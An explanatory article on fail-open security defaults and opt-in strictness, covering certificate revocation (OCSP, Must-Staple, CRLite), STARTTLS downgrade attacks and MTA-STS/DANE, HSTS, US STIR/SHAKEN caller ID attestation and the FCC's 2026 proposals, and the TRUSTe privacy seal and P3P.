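Fail-open defaults are tolerable when protection is missing by accident or because a participant never adopted it. They protect much less against an attacker who can cause the failure, because the attacker will do so every time.

Suppose ten in a million connections are attacks that a check would catch, and the check gets no answer 1% of the time for innocent reasons. A fail-open browser, which connects anyway when no answer arrives, catches about 99% of the attacks if attackers cannot block the answer, but none if they can. When they can, a missing answer is a hundred times as likely in an attack as in an honest connection. But attacks are so rare that a fail-closed browser, which refuses to connect without an answer, would refuse about 10,000 honest connections to stop the ten attacks.

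Connections that continue after a failed security check have been a problem for certificate checks, encryption between mail servers, and HTTPS. Attackers usually exploit the problem in mail encryption and HTTPS with a downgrade attack, which makes a protected connection look unsupported so that the two sides continue without protection.

### Asking whether a certificate is still good

A thief who copies the private key of hotel.example can impersonate the hotel's site until its certificate expires. The hotel can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, but guests' browsers then need a way to check whether it has been revoked. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser queries the authority while connecting and gets a signed answer, typically valid for a few days. Browsers that received no answer completed the connection anyway.

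Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Chrome, criticized this default in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, comparing the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use the stolen key, the thief must intercept a guest's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, and can then also block the browser's query to the authority.

A thief close to the hotel's servers might not be able to block the query, but Langley described two ways around the check in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). The thief can supply an answer that the authority signed before the revocation, or use control of the site to get a new certificate. Langley made an exception for signed programs, because someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually cannot also block the victim's OCSP queries. A fail-open check therefore still stops some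 of these attacks.

Browser makers had good reasons not to block connections when a certificate check got no answer. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page until a guest signs in, including the query needed to check that page's certificate. Blocking unchecked connections would also mean that an outage at a certificate authority took down every site that used its certificates, which would make the authority a tempting target. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, queried 536 OCSP services every hour for four months from six places around the world. More than a third of the services had at least one outage. When the certificate authority Comodo's service failed for two hours, no answer was available in three of the six places for almost 163,000 of the million most popular sites. Google Trust Services' *Incident affecting OCSP*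 (2026) records a disruption of more than an hour that April.

Even a successful check delayed the connection, by a median of about 0.3 seconds and an average of nearly a second, according to Langley in 2012. Each query also revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. In browsers that failed open, users had these drawbacks for a check that an attacker could disable. Chrome stopped making these queries by default in most cases and began downloading a short list of important revocations instead. An attacker can block those downloads too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack.

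### Certificates that demand fresh proof

Engineers first tried to repair OCSP with "stapling", in which the website fetches the authority's signed answer in advance and sends it with its certificate. This protects visitors' privacy and saves time, but a thief with a stolen key can leave the answer out.

Must-Staple put a mark inside the certificate that told browsers to refuse the connection unless the server also sent a recent statement that the certificate had not been revoked. Someone who stole the certificate's private key could not remove the mark without invalidating the certificate authority's signature. The thief could still use a statement issued before the revocation, but only for the few days until it expired.

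Hardly any sites used Must-Staple. In April 2018 Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates, and only 100 of those belonged to the million most popular sites. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, and its iPhone version did not. Apache and Nginx, the two web server programs they tested, both handled stapling incorrectly. A site that adopted Must-Staple therefore risked going offline because of someone else's outage or its own server's faults, to protect only the visitors who used Firefox.

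Chung and colleagues thought that a few large authorities, browser makers and software developers could make Must-Staple practical, but Chrome's developers were not persuaded. In *Feature request*, a thread on the mailing list for Chromium, the project behind Chrome, one participant said user metrics showed that Must-Staple was "not quite ready for prime time". Another asked whether those metrics were public.

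Let's Encrypt, which had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 study, dropped the feature in 2025. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) attributes the decision to the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from popular server software. Let's Encrypt then switched off OCSP itself on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy, because a government could compel a certificate authority to record who visited which site. The service had handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak earlier that year (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

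The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on standards, had already made OCSP, the protocol for asking an authority whether a certificate has been revoked, optional in *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). It required authorities to publish lists of revoked certificates instead. The full lists come to about 300 megabytes, too much for every browser to download daily. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox compresses them to about 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and searches it locally, so it sends no query that an attacker could block or an authority could record. Chrome's list was twice as large but covered only about 1% of revocations.

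Short-lived certificates make revocation less important. Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to request one that lasts 160 hours (McPherrin 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Revocation works only if the browser receives notice of it, which an attacker can block. The browser rejects an expired certificate without any notice, so the attacker would have to get a new one. An outage at the certificate authority also does less harm than it would under fail-closed OCSP, because a site that renews its certificate halfway through its life has about three days to deal with the problem.

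These certificates suit only owners who have fully automated renewal, so Let's Encrypt keeps them optional. But in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), the CA/Browser Forum voted, with no votes against, to cut the maximum lifetime of all publicly trusted website certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. This limit doesn't depend on site owners volunteering, as Must-Staple did.

### Removing one line from a mail server's greeting

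Mail servers use STARTTLS, a feature that dates from 2002, to hide a message's contents from anyone along the route. SPF and DKIM do not do this. When one server connects to another, the receiving server lists the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sending server asks to switch to encryption before it transmits the message.

The receiving mail server sends its list of supported features unencrypted. Anyone who controls part of the route can delete the STARTTLS line, which offers encryption. The sending server then delivers the message unencrypted, as it would to a server that does not support encryption, and neither server reports an error.

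Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, looked for this tampering across the internet. Many mail servers repeat an unrecognised command in their error message, which let the team check whether the command had arrived intact. In April 2015 they tried to start encrypted connections with 8.9 million mail servers. About 4.2 million did not start encryption, and 623,635 of these repeated the command they had received. Nearly all repeated it correctly, which meant they did not support it. But 5,756 had received something else, usually a row of Xs, so a device on the route must have altered the command.

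The team then searched the servers' feature lists for similar alterations and found another 35,649 cases. The total of 41,405 servers was probably an undercount, because the method could not detect devices that deleted the line completely. To estimate how much mail was at risk, the team calculated the share of each country's messages to Gmail that came from the affected addresses during one week.

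| Country | Share of messages to Gmail from affected addresses |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 96.1% |
| Iraq | 25.6% |
| Papua New Guinea | 25.0% |
| Nepal | 24.3% |
| Kenya | 24.1% |
| Uganda | 23.3% |
| Lesotho | 20.3% |

The share was much lower in most other countries, though it reached 3.7% in Denmark. EFF also relayed reports that internet providers in the United States and Thailand had removed the STARTTLS line from customers' traffic.

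These figures do not show that governments were spying on the mail. Cisco advertised security devices that replaced the command with Xs so they could inspect messages for attacks. Among the 423 networks where every mail server was affected, 43% belonged to corporations, and others to banks, hospitals and airports. Durumeric and colleagues suspected that some administrators did not know the setting exposed their users' mail. Whatever the motive, the messages crossed the public internet unencrypted, where others could read them.

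A sending server could not safely treat a missing STARTTLS line as an attack. In the same study, 18.2% of popular domains with mail servers did not support encryption, so a sender that required it could not have delivered mail to them. All five leading mail server programs tested fell back to unencrypted delivery.

### The case for encryption that an attacker can remove

Langley's seat-belt criticism seems to apply to STARTTLS as well, but Dukhovni argues in *Opportunistic Security* (RFC 7435) that encryption still defeats a passive eavesdropper, who copies traffic without changing it, even when neither side verifies the other's identity. Such an eavesdropper cannot exploit the fail-open default, because that requires interfering with the connection to delete the STARTTLS line. OCSP had no comparable benefit for browsers, since anyone able to use a revoked certificate against a visitor was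 already interfering with the connection.

Requiring valid certificates would have left much more mail unprotected. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 34.2% of popular mail domains had a trusted certificate that matched their mail server's name, and 0.6% had one that matched the domain itself. APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024) lists three options for a server that receives a certificate it does not trust: encrypt anyway, send the message unencrypted, or refuse to send it. Most servers encrypt anyway. An impostor could still read the message, but encryption protects it from everyone else on the route.

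The permissive approach also let encryption spread quickly. The encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing messages rose from 52% to 80% between January 2014 and April 2015. Much of the increase came within three weeks in May 2014, probably because Yahoo and Outlook turned encryption on. They could do so and still deliver mail to servers that had not.

Encryption also forces a determined spy to use methods that others can detect. Durumeric and colleagues could count altered commands, but a similar scan could not have revealed who was silently copying traffic. Dukhovni's argument is therefore strong when the threat is mass surveillance, but much weaker for a journalist whose internet provider is willing to tamper with a particular connection.

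### Mail domains that insist on encryption

Two standards let a domain's owner tell senders in advance that the domain supports encryption. To use the newer one, MTA-STS, an owner such as a hotel publishes a short DNS record and puts a policy file on a secure website. The file lists the hotel's mail servers and sets how long senders should remember the policy. In "enforce" mode, a sender that follows the standard must not deliver a message if the STARTTLS line is missing or the server's certificate is invalid. In "testing" mode, the sender may deliver the message anyway, and the hotel can receive a report of the failure.

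Once a sender has stored the policy, an attacker who deletes the STARTTLS line can stop the message from arriving but cannot read it. A sender that has never contacted the hotel has no stored policy, so an attacker who hides the DNS record during the first contact can still force unencrypted delivery.

DANE, the older standard, avoids this weakness by putting a fingerprint of the mail server's key in the DNS and protecting it with DNSSEC, a system of signatures for DNS records. DNSSEC also lets a sender verify that a record does not exist, so an attacker cannot hide a record and pretend it is missing. But both sides need DNSSEC. APNIC put its use at around 5% of domains and noted that several large email providers, including Gmail, did not support it.

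The share of the million most popular domains with an MTA-STS policy rose from 0.3% at the start of 2024 to 0.7% at the start of 2026, according to *MTA-STS adoption*, a scan by URIports, a company that sells email monitoring. Not all MTA-STS policies require encryption. In April 2025, 54.2% of valid policies used "enforce" and 44.8% used "testing", according to URIports' *MTA-STS Survey Update 2025* (2025).

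Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025), in *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, found lower adoption rates in a much larger sample, 87 million domains. In September 2024, the rates ranged from 0.07% for .com to 0.13% for .org. Of the roughly 68,000 domains with an MTA-STS record, 29.6% had set it up incorrectly. Most of these errors would not block mail, but they could leave the domain without the protection its owner thought it had. Only 19.6% of the sending domains in their data checked the policy before delivering mail. Google and Microsoft both check, so the share of messages sent with a check may be considerably higher.

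DANE appears to cover many more domains than MTA-STS. DMARCguard's *what is dane* cites a running survey by Dukhovni that counts about 3.95 million, many of them in the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic or with a few large hosting companies. Ashiq and colleagues give a likely reason. A hosting company that sets up DANE on its mail servers protects every domain that uses them, whereas each domain owner has to set up MTA-STS separately. HTTPS also spread fastest where hosts set it up for their customers.

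### Sites that refuse to use HTTP

Browsers face a similar downgrade attack. Suppose a guest types "hotel.example" and the browser tries HTTP first, expecting the site to redirect it to HTTPS. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network can intercept that first request, connect to the hotel's site over HTTPS and pass the pages back to the guest over HTTP. The hotel's server receives an ordinary secure connection, and the attacker can read everything the guest types. In 2009, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released a tool that automated this attack. Five years later, Langley observed that it still worked against most sites, so attackers had little need to use revoked certificates.

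The remedy is HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which became an internet standard in 2012. The hotel's site sends an extra line with its pages:

`Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains`

For the next year (31,536,000 seconds), the guest's browser changes any HTTP address on the hotel's domain or its subdomains to HTTPS before sending anything. If the certificate is invalid, the browser refuses to connect, and the guest cannot click past the error. Chrome's newer warning before HTTP pages also covers sites that have not committed to HTTPS, but it lets people continue.

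A browser accepts the HSTS line only over HTTPS, so an attacker who intercepts the guest's first visit can keep the browser from receiving it. Browsers therefore come with a preload list of domains that they must always contact over HTTPS. Google maintains the list for Chrome, and other major browsers use lists based on it. Site owners can apply to add their domains, and the list also includes some whole domain endings, such as .app and .dev.

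### Failing closed only for those who ask

With Must-Staple, MTA-STS, DANE and HSTS, a participant declares in advance that missing protection should count as a failure. Receivers can then refuse a connection when an adopter's protection is missing, while still connecting to participants that haven't adopted the protocol. Ozment and Schechter proposed the same approach for signed email, and a strict DMARC policy works in a similar way.

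The declaration makes a failure much stronger evidence of an attack. In 2015, 18% of mail domains did not support encryption. At that rate, 1,800 of 10,000 domains would have no STARTTLS line. If attackers deleted the line for 1% of the rest, it would be missing at another 82, so attacks would account for about 4% of missing lines. In Ashiq and colleagues' data, about 0.9% of domains with MTA-STS had errors that would make compliant senders refuse to deliver. At that rate, if 10,000 domains had all declared a policy, 90 would fail by mistake. If attackers again targeted 1% of the rest, another 99 would fail, so attacks would account for about 52% of failures.

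Refusing to connect is also easier to justify because the owner asked for it and can fix any mistakes. However, each kind of declaration leaves something exposed.

| Declaration | Where the receiver finds it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Must-Staple | In the certificate | The few days for which an old answer stays valid |
| HSTS | In the browser's memory of an earlier visit | The first visit, and any visit after the memory expires |
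| HSTS preload list | In the browser itself | Visitors whose browsers predate the site's listing |
| MTA-STS | In the sender's stored copy of the policy | The first message, and any message after the copy expires |
| DANE | In a signed DNS record | Mail from senders that do not check DANE |

Like website certificates, these declarations don't show that the participants making them are honest. They also don't help participants that never make one, and more than 99% of popular domains have never made one for MTA-STS.

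The commitment is also hard for owners to undo. A site that joins the preload list and later needs HTTP may wait months for its removal to reach everyone's browser. To drop MTA-STS safely, an owner must publish a policy of "none", wait for senders' copies of the old policy to expire, and only then delete the record and the file. Some delay is unavoidable, because if senders discarded a policy as soon as they could no longer find it, an attacker could cancel it just by blocking their access.

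## Caller ID authentication in the United States

Adopting HSTS or MTA-STS is voluntary, but American phone carriers must authenticate caller ID on the internet-based parts of their networks. A federal law, the TRACED Act, requires them to do this using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Even so, only about half of calls arrive with a signature, and the carriers that sign include some of the worst sources of robocalls.

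Callers can easily fake the number shown on a phone's screen, so a scammer can appear to be calling from a bank. Carriers cannot block every call whose displayed number differs from the line that placed it without also blocking legitimate calls, such as those from a hotel reservations desk that displays the hotel's main number.

### One signed call

Suppose a hotel phones a guest. The hotel's phone company, the originating carrier, adds a small signed file to the message that sets up the call. The file contains the hotel's number, the carrier's identity and a grade of A, B or C. Any carriers in between should pass the file along. The guest's carrier fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

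The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American phone companies. Its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), describe the conditions for each grade.

| Grade | What the originating or gateway carrier asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The carrier assigned the hotel its number |
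| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The hotel displays a number from another carrier |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | The call enters from abroad through a gateway |

An A is supposed to mean that the number is genuine. A B or C means only that the carrier does not know.

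Each carrier grades its own customers, and nobody checks the grade before the call goes out. The industry standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and relies on the carrier's concern for its reputation to keep it careful. The separate companies that issue carriers' signing certificates never learn which grades the carriers give, according to *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026), a filing by the industry body that governs the system. The signature is an attestation because an identifiable company vouches for the claim, but that company also earns money from carrying the call.

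A provider can give a call an A-level attestation with little verification. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used a deepfake of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

### Why a legal requirement reaches only half of calls

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls that month arrived with a signature. TransNexus sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls. Its figures cover calls that hundreds of its customers received from other phone companies, not a national sample.

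The main obstacle is old equipment. The signature travels in a part of the call message that exists only on internet-based networks, so it is lost if any carrier along the route uses older switches. The law does not require signatures on older networks.

Resellers that do not control the necessary equipment are exempt from signing calls, although the carrier that puts their calls onto the network should sign them. Carriers that cannot obtain the credential needed for a signing certificate are also exempt, as are small satellite providers. These last two exemptions cover few companies. The FCC found that 338 filings, 3.2% of those in its database, claimed the credential exemption, and 272 of the 338 gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption. Only nine providers claimed the satellite exemption.

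The largest carriers have mostly replaced their old equipment. TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, reported that 84% of calls between seven large carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls originating with other carriers. For the whole year, TNS (2026) put the figures at 85% between the large carriers and 17.5% between smaller ones. It attributed the gap to smaller carriers' slower move to internet-based networks, which costs money and needs technical staff that many of them lack.

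Whether a call arrives with a signature depends on the route it takes as well as on which carriers have adopted the standard. In 2023 only 17% of calls from the largest carriers to smaller ones arrived signed, according to TNS (2024), even though the largest carriers signed most of the calls they sent each other. A carrier that has adopted the standard can therefore look to some receiving carriers as if it has not.

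A missing signature is therefore hard to interpret. The call may have come from a rural exchange with old switches, or lost its signature on the way. The carrier may have broken the law by not signing, or deliberately sent the call over an older network to remove the signature. TransNexus told the FCC that the share of calls with signatures fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, partly because calls were routed over older networks. A group of business associations said that scammers chose such routes on purpose. This tactic resembles the downgrade attack on mail encryption, except that the sender's side removes the protection.

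The share has since recovered. It was 42.7% in March 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026), and August's 54.8% was the highest the company had recorded.

### An informative grade that some carriers abuse

On average, the grades do help to identify robocalls. These are TransNexus's figures for August 2026:

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
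|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Calls signed with a C-level attestation were nearly five times as likely to be robocalls as calls signed with an A-level attestation. Yet the ten carriers with the highest shares of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Both can be true if those carriers sign only a small part of the traffic. Suppose 10,000 calls carry an A grade. Ordinary carriers sign 9,900 of them, including 99 robocalls, and a few abusive carriers sign the other 100, including 61 robocalls. In total, 160 of the calls, or 1.6%, are robocalls. A receiver that looks only at the grade would treat all 10,000 calls alike, but one that also tracks the signer could single out the 100 calls with a 61% robocall rate.

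The ten worst signers also did not stand out in how often they gave an A. They gave one to 71% of the calls they signed, the same proportion as among all the signed calls in the table. The match may be partly an accident of the data, because the shares in the table add up to 47.5% of calls, while TransNexus reports that 54.8% were signed and does not explain the 7.3-percentage-point difference. If none of the missing calls had an A, the overall proportion would be 62%. The proportion among the worst signers also varies, and in March it was 89.8%.

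The August figures do not show whether signed calls are more or less likely to be robocalls than unsigned ones, so they cannot establish whether signing suffers from the adverse selection that Edelman found among privacy seals. TransNexus gives a robocall rate of 3.2% for "all calls" but does not make clear whether that includes unsigned calls. If it does, the rate among calls outside the three graded groups would be about 3.5%, slightly below the rate for B. Otherwise, the 3.2% figure provides no information about unsigned calls.

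The grades look much less reliable when the calls are known to be spoofed. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC that they had analysed 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and that more than half had an A or a B. TNS examined calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and carriers outside the top tier had given an A to 57%.

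A call can correctly receive an A and still be a scam. NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group, pointed out in joint comments with two other organisations that callers can rent phone numbers temporarily. A scammer who does this has a right to the number and can qualify for an A, much as a phishing site can get a valid certificate for a domain it controls. Other scammers use SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and place calls from inside a mobile network, where the carrier treats the calls as coming from its own subscribers.

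At August's rates, blocking every call with a C attestation would stop about 12 other calls for each robocall, so it would be worthwhile only if a robocall did more than 12 times as much harm as an ordinary call did good. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may receive a C and that carriers might then block them.

The signer's identity may be more useful than the grade. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) encourages receiving carriers to consider each signer's reputation. As with email domains, reputation works only if a signer with a bad one cannot easily return under a new name. Investigators can also use the signature to trace a call to the company that put it on the network,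 and STI-GA describes this tracing as the purpose of the system.

### The FCC's 2026 proposals

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed to tighten the grading rules. A carrier could give an A if it had assigned the number itself, or if its customer presented a certificate from the company that had. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which had been enough for Lingo, would not count. The FCC also asked whether to allow other kinds of proof. Carriers would have to follow the FCC's customer-identification rules before giving an A or a B, and could not sell better grades or deliberately grade calls too high or too low. ZipDX had presented evidence that some carriers grade calls too low because they want less scrutiny of them.

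These rules would make it harder for a scammer to fool an honest carrier, but they would do less about a dishonest one, which could assign numbers to scammers itself and then truthfully give their calls an A-level attestation.

The FCC therefore also wants carriers to vet the companies that send them calls, known as upstream providers. Carriers must already take "reasonable and effective steps" to keep those companies from sending high volumes of illegal traffic, but state attorneys general note in a filing that the rule gives little or no further guidance (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026). Under the FCC's proposal, carriers would have to act against illegal calls at any volume. They would collect and verify information about an upstream provider's owners, premises, finances and past investigations, then monitor its traffic and respond to problems. The FCC considers this vetting practical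 because its database lists only 10,872 voice providers, while the country has 471 million retail phone connections.

STI-GA would have to run similar checks before giving a carrier the credential it needs to sign calls, and would have to expel carriers that break the rules. The FCC complained that STI-GA had permanently revoked credentials on its own initiative only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. STI-GA replied that it had investigated every complaint. It had also revoked credentials after FCC enforcement actions, and some carriers had corrected their grading before or after losing their credentials.

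To increase coverage, the FCC proposed to end the exemption for carriers that cannot obtain the credential, and asked whether to end the exemption for satellite providers. Resellers would still not have to sign calls, but those that serve callers directly would choose the grade. The proposal would bar carriers from deliberately using an older network when a route that preserves the signature is available. An intermediate carrier in the United States that received an unsigned call from an older network would have to sign it before passing it on over the internet.

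The boldest proposal would block unsigned internet-based calls, except emergency and other public-safety calls. Gateway carriers could still accept unsigned calls from abroad. If all carriers had to sign such calls before passing them on within the United States, a missing signature would rarely have an innocent explanation, and the FCC considers calls without one "presumptively unlawful". Unsigned calls would still go through on older connections, which cannot carry signatures.

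Scammers could respond by moving to older networks, a risk the FCC acknowledges. A separate 2025 proposal would require authentication there too, but the law firm Mintz (2025) reports that carrier groups opposed it, arguing that the money would be better spent on replacing the old equipment. Replacement would solve the problem more completely, but calls on the older networks would remain unauthenticated until it was done.

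STI-GA objected most strongly to its own proposed role. Its board consists mainly of carriers and people appointed by their trade associations, and the FCC wants STI-GA to refuse credentials to applicants that seem unlikely to obey the rules. Board members would then decide, based on a prediction, whether potential competitors could enter the market. STI-GA also argues that Congress never gave the FCC authority over it, and that the FCC should enforce its own rules.

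The conflict of interest is real, but giving the job to the FCC would solve the problem only if the FCC also changed its practices. STI-GA requires applicants to register in the FCC's database, but the FCC accepts every registration and removes bad actors only afterwards. A dishonest carrier can therefore get a signing credential without either body first checking whether it is a legitimate business.

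The Voice on the Net Coalition (2026), which represents internet-calling companies, asked for lighter requirements, in proportion to the problem and to each provider's role. Privacy advocates object to the companion proposal on customer identification. Liu and Quintin (2026), in *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, argue that it would make carriers collect large amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number, without stopping the flood of unwanted calls.

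The FCC does not appear to have adopted the May proposals by early December 2026. In September it proposed a public scorecard of how well providers fight illegal robocalls (Revell, 2026, *FCC proposes Robocall Scorecard to rate how well providers protect consumers*). In November it used its existing powers to give carriers two days to stop accepting traffic from eight providers that had failed to answer repeated requests to trace suspicious calls (Telecompaper, 2026, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*). The FCC punished these providers for ignoring investigators, so signing their calls validly would not have prevented this.

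## Privacy seals and machine-readable privacy policies

Privacy seals and privacy policies concern a website's conduct, such as whether it will sell a visitor's email address, whereas email signatures, website certificates and caller ID grades mainly help a receiver identify the other party. Two privacy schemes from the early web, the TRUSTe seal and a standard called P3P, attracted enough sites for researchers to study which ones signed up and whether their claims were accurate.

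### Which websites bought a seal

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to display beside forms asking for personal data. An applicant described its own privacy practices, agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaints process and paid up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

Edelman looked up TRUSTe's members in a list of about 529,000 popular sites and judged every site by data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board. The comparison included a second seal, from BBBOnline, a programme of the Better Business Bureau (BBB).

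| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Fifty of TRUSTe's members failed, but only about 23 would have if they had failed at the same rate as other sites. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have considered the site about twice as likely to fail. The absence of a seal should have changed the visitor's estimate almost not at all, because only 0.17% of the sites had one.

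The gap remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether a site's address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the association was weaker but still statistically significant, so complexity probably explains only part of the gap.

Edelman blames easy certification and TRUSTe's fees, which it earned only from sites it certified. Because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts, dishonest sites could get the seal about as easily as honest ones, and a seal distinguishes the two only if it is harder for dishonest sites to get. TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

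If the seal was a bad sign, visitors should eventually have ignored it and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so the good reputation of TRUSTe's first members helped later, worse ones. The membership records fit this explanation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, apparently because it covers all members, not just those on the list of popular sites. The trend is less certain than it looks because it relies on SiteAdvisor's later ratings, so a site that was honest in 2000 and turned bad in 2005 counts as bad throughout.

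BBBOnline was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Only three of its 287 members failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, but chance could account for the difference. Edelman writes that the advantage persists among complex sites, yet the published regression for those sites has the opposite sign and is not statistically significant either. The data therefore show no clear adverse selection at BBBOnline, but they do not establish that sites with its seal were more trustworthy than others.

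Stricter checks also limited how far the seal could spread. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants. The BBB's other seal, for reliability, involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than those in the privacy programme.

### What TRUSTe's reply answers

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study and called its own process rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and all successful applicants had to change their policies, practices or websites first.

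Both figures are compatible with adverse selection. Suppose 100 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 12, all of them bad. If 5.4% of the other 88 are also bad, about five bad sites get the seal. TRUSTe would have caught 12 of about 17 bad applicants, and its members would still be worse than the average site.

The 100% figure shows that TRUSTe asked for changes, but not how much those changes helped visitors. In a comment below the reply, TRUSTe's Carolyn Hodge wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. If TRUSTe succeeded, its members could have improved after joining and still been worse than average. Neither side presented the data needed to test this, which would have to cover the same sites before and after certification.

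TRUSTe's objection to using SiteAdvisor as a measure of privacy was stronger. It said the seal meant that a site followed its published privacy policy and gave visitors an informed choice. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not limit how many emails a site could send. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have followed that policy. Edelman's result therefore shows that members were more likely to do things visitors dislike, but it does not show that they were more likely to break their own policies.

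Edelman replies that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe also had at least one serious failure by its own standard. It cleared Gratis Internet in 2004 after users complained, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold 7.2 million users' details in violation of its privacy policy. TRUSTe says it publicly expelled the company before the attorney general sued.

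TRUSTe also said it had listed one of the sites Edelman criticised, FunWebProducts, by mistake. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* names six near-identical sites that seem to have been listed by the same mistake. Even if all seven were among the 50 bad sites, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

It is harder to tell whether the seal attracted the worst sites in each line of business or whether risky lines of business had more use for it. A company that gives away prizes in return for personal data has more need to reassure visitors than a local newspaper does, and more opportunities to misuse what it collects. Edelman's controls are too crude to compare certified prize sites with uncertified ones. The seal is a bad sign either way for a visitor who knows nothing else about the site, but someone choosing between two prize sites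 could not conclude from these figures that the one with the seal was worse.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. It later filed a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual recertifications it promised (FTC, 2015). The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. Most of the missed checks must have come after Edelman's data, so they do not explain the earlier result. But because of them, a visitor in 2010 could not assume that anyone had recently reviewed a site with the seal.

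### Privacy codes for browsers

People have to notice a seal and decide what it means. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an attempt to let browsers do this for them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published it in 2002. Under P3P, a website described its practices in a full policy file. It could also send a "compact policy", a string of short codes, along with its cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser to recognise visitors. One common string was:

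`CAO PSA OUR`

The first code means that visitors can see their contact details and some of the other data the site holds about them. The second means that the site analyses data under an ID instead of a name. The third means that the site shares data only with companies that help it fulfil requests. The string is incomplete because it leaves out what kinds of data the site collects and how long it keeps them.

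Microsoft's Internet Explorer used compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. Its default setting was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one the person is visiting, such as an advertising network. But the browser ignored codes it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing.

| What a site sent with a third-party cookie | Internet Explorer's default response |
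|---|---|
| No compact policy | Block |
| Accurate codes admitting that it collects identifying data without offering a choice | Block |
| Accurate codes describing acceptable practices | Accept |
| Meaningless codes | Accept |

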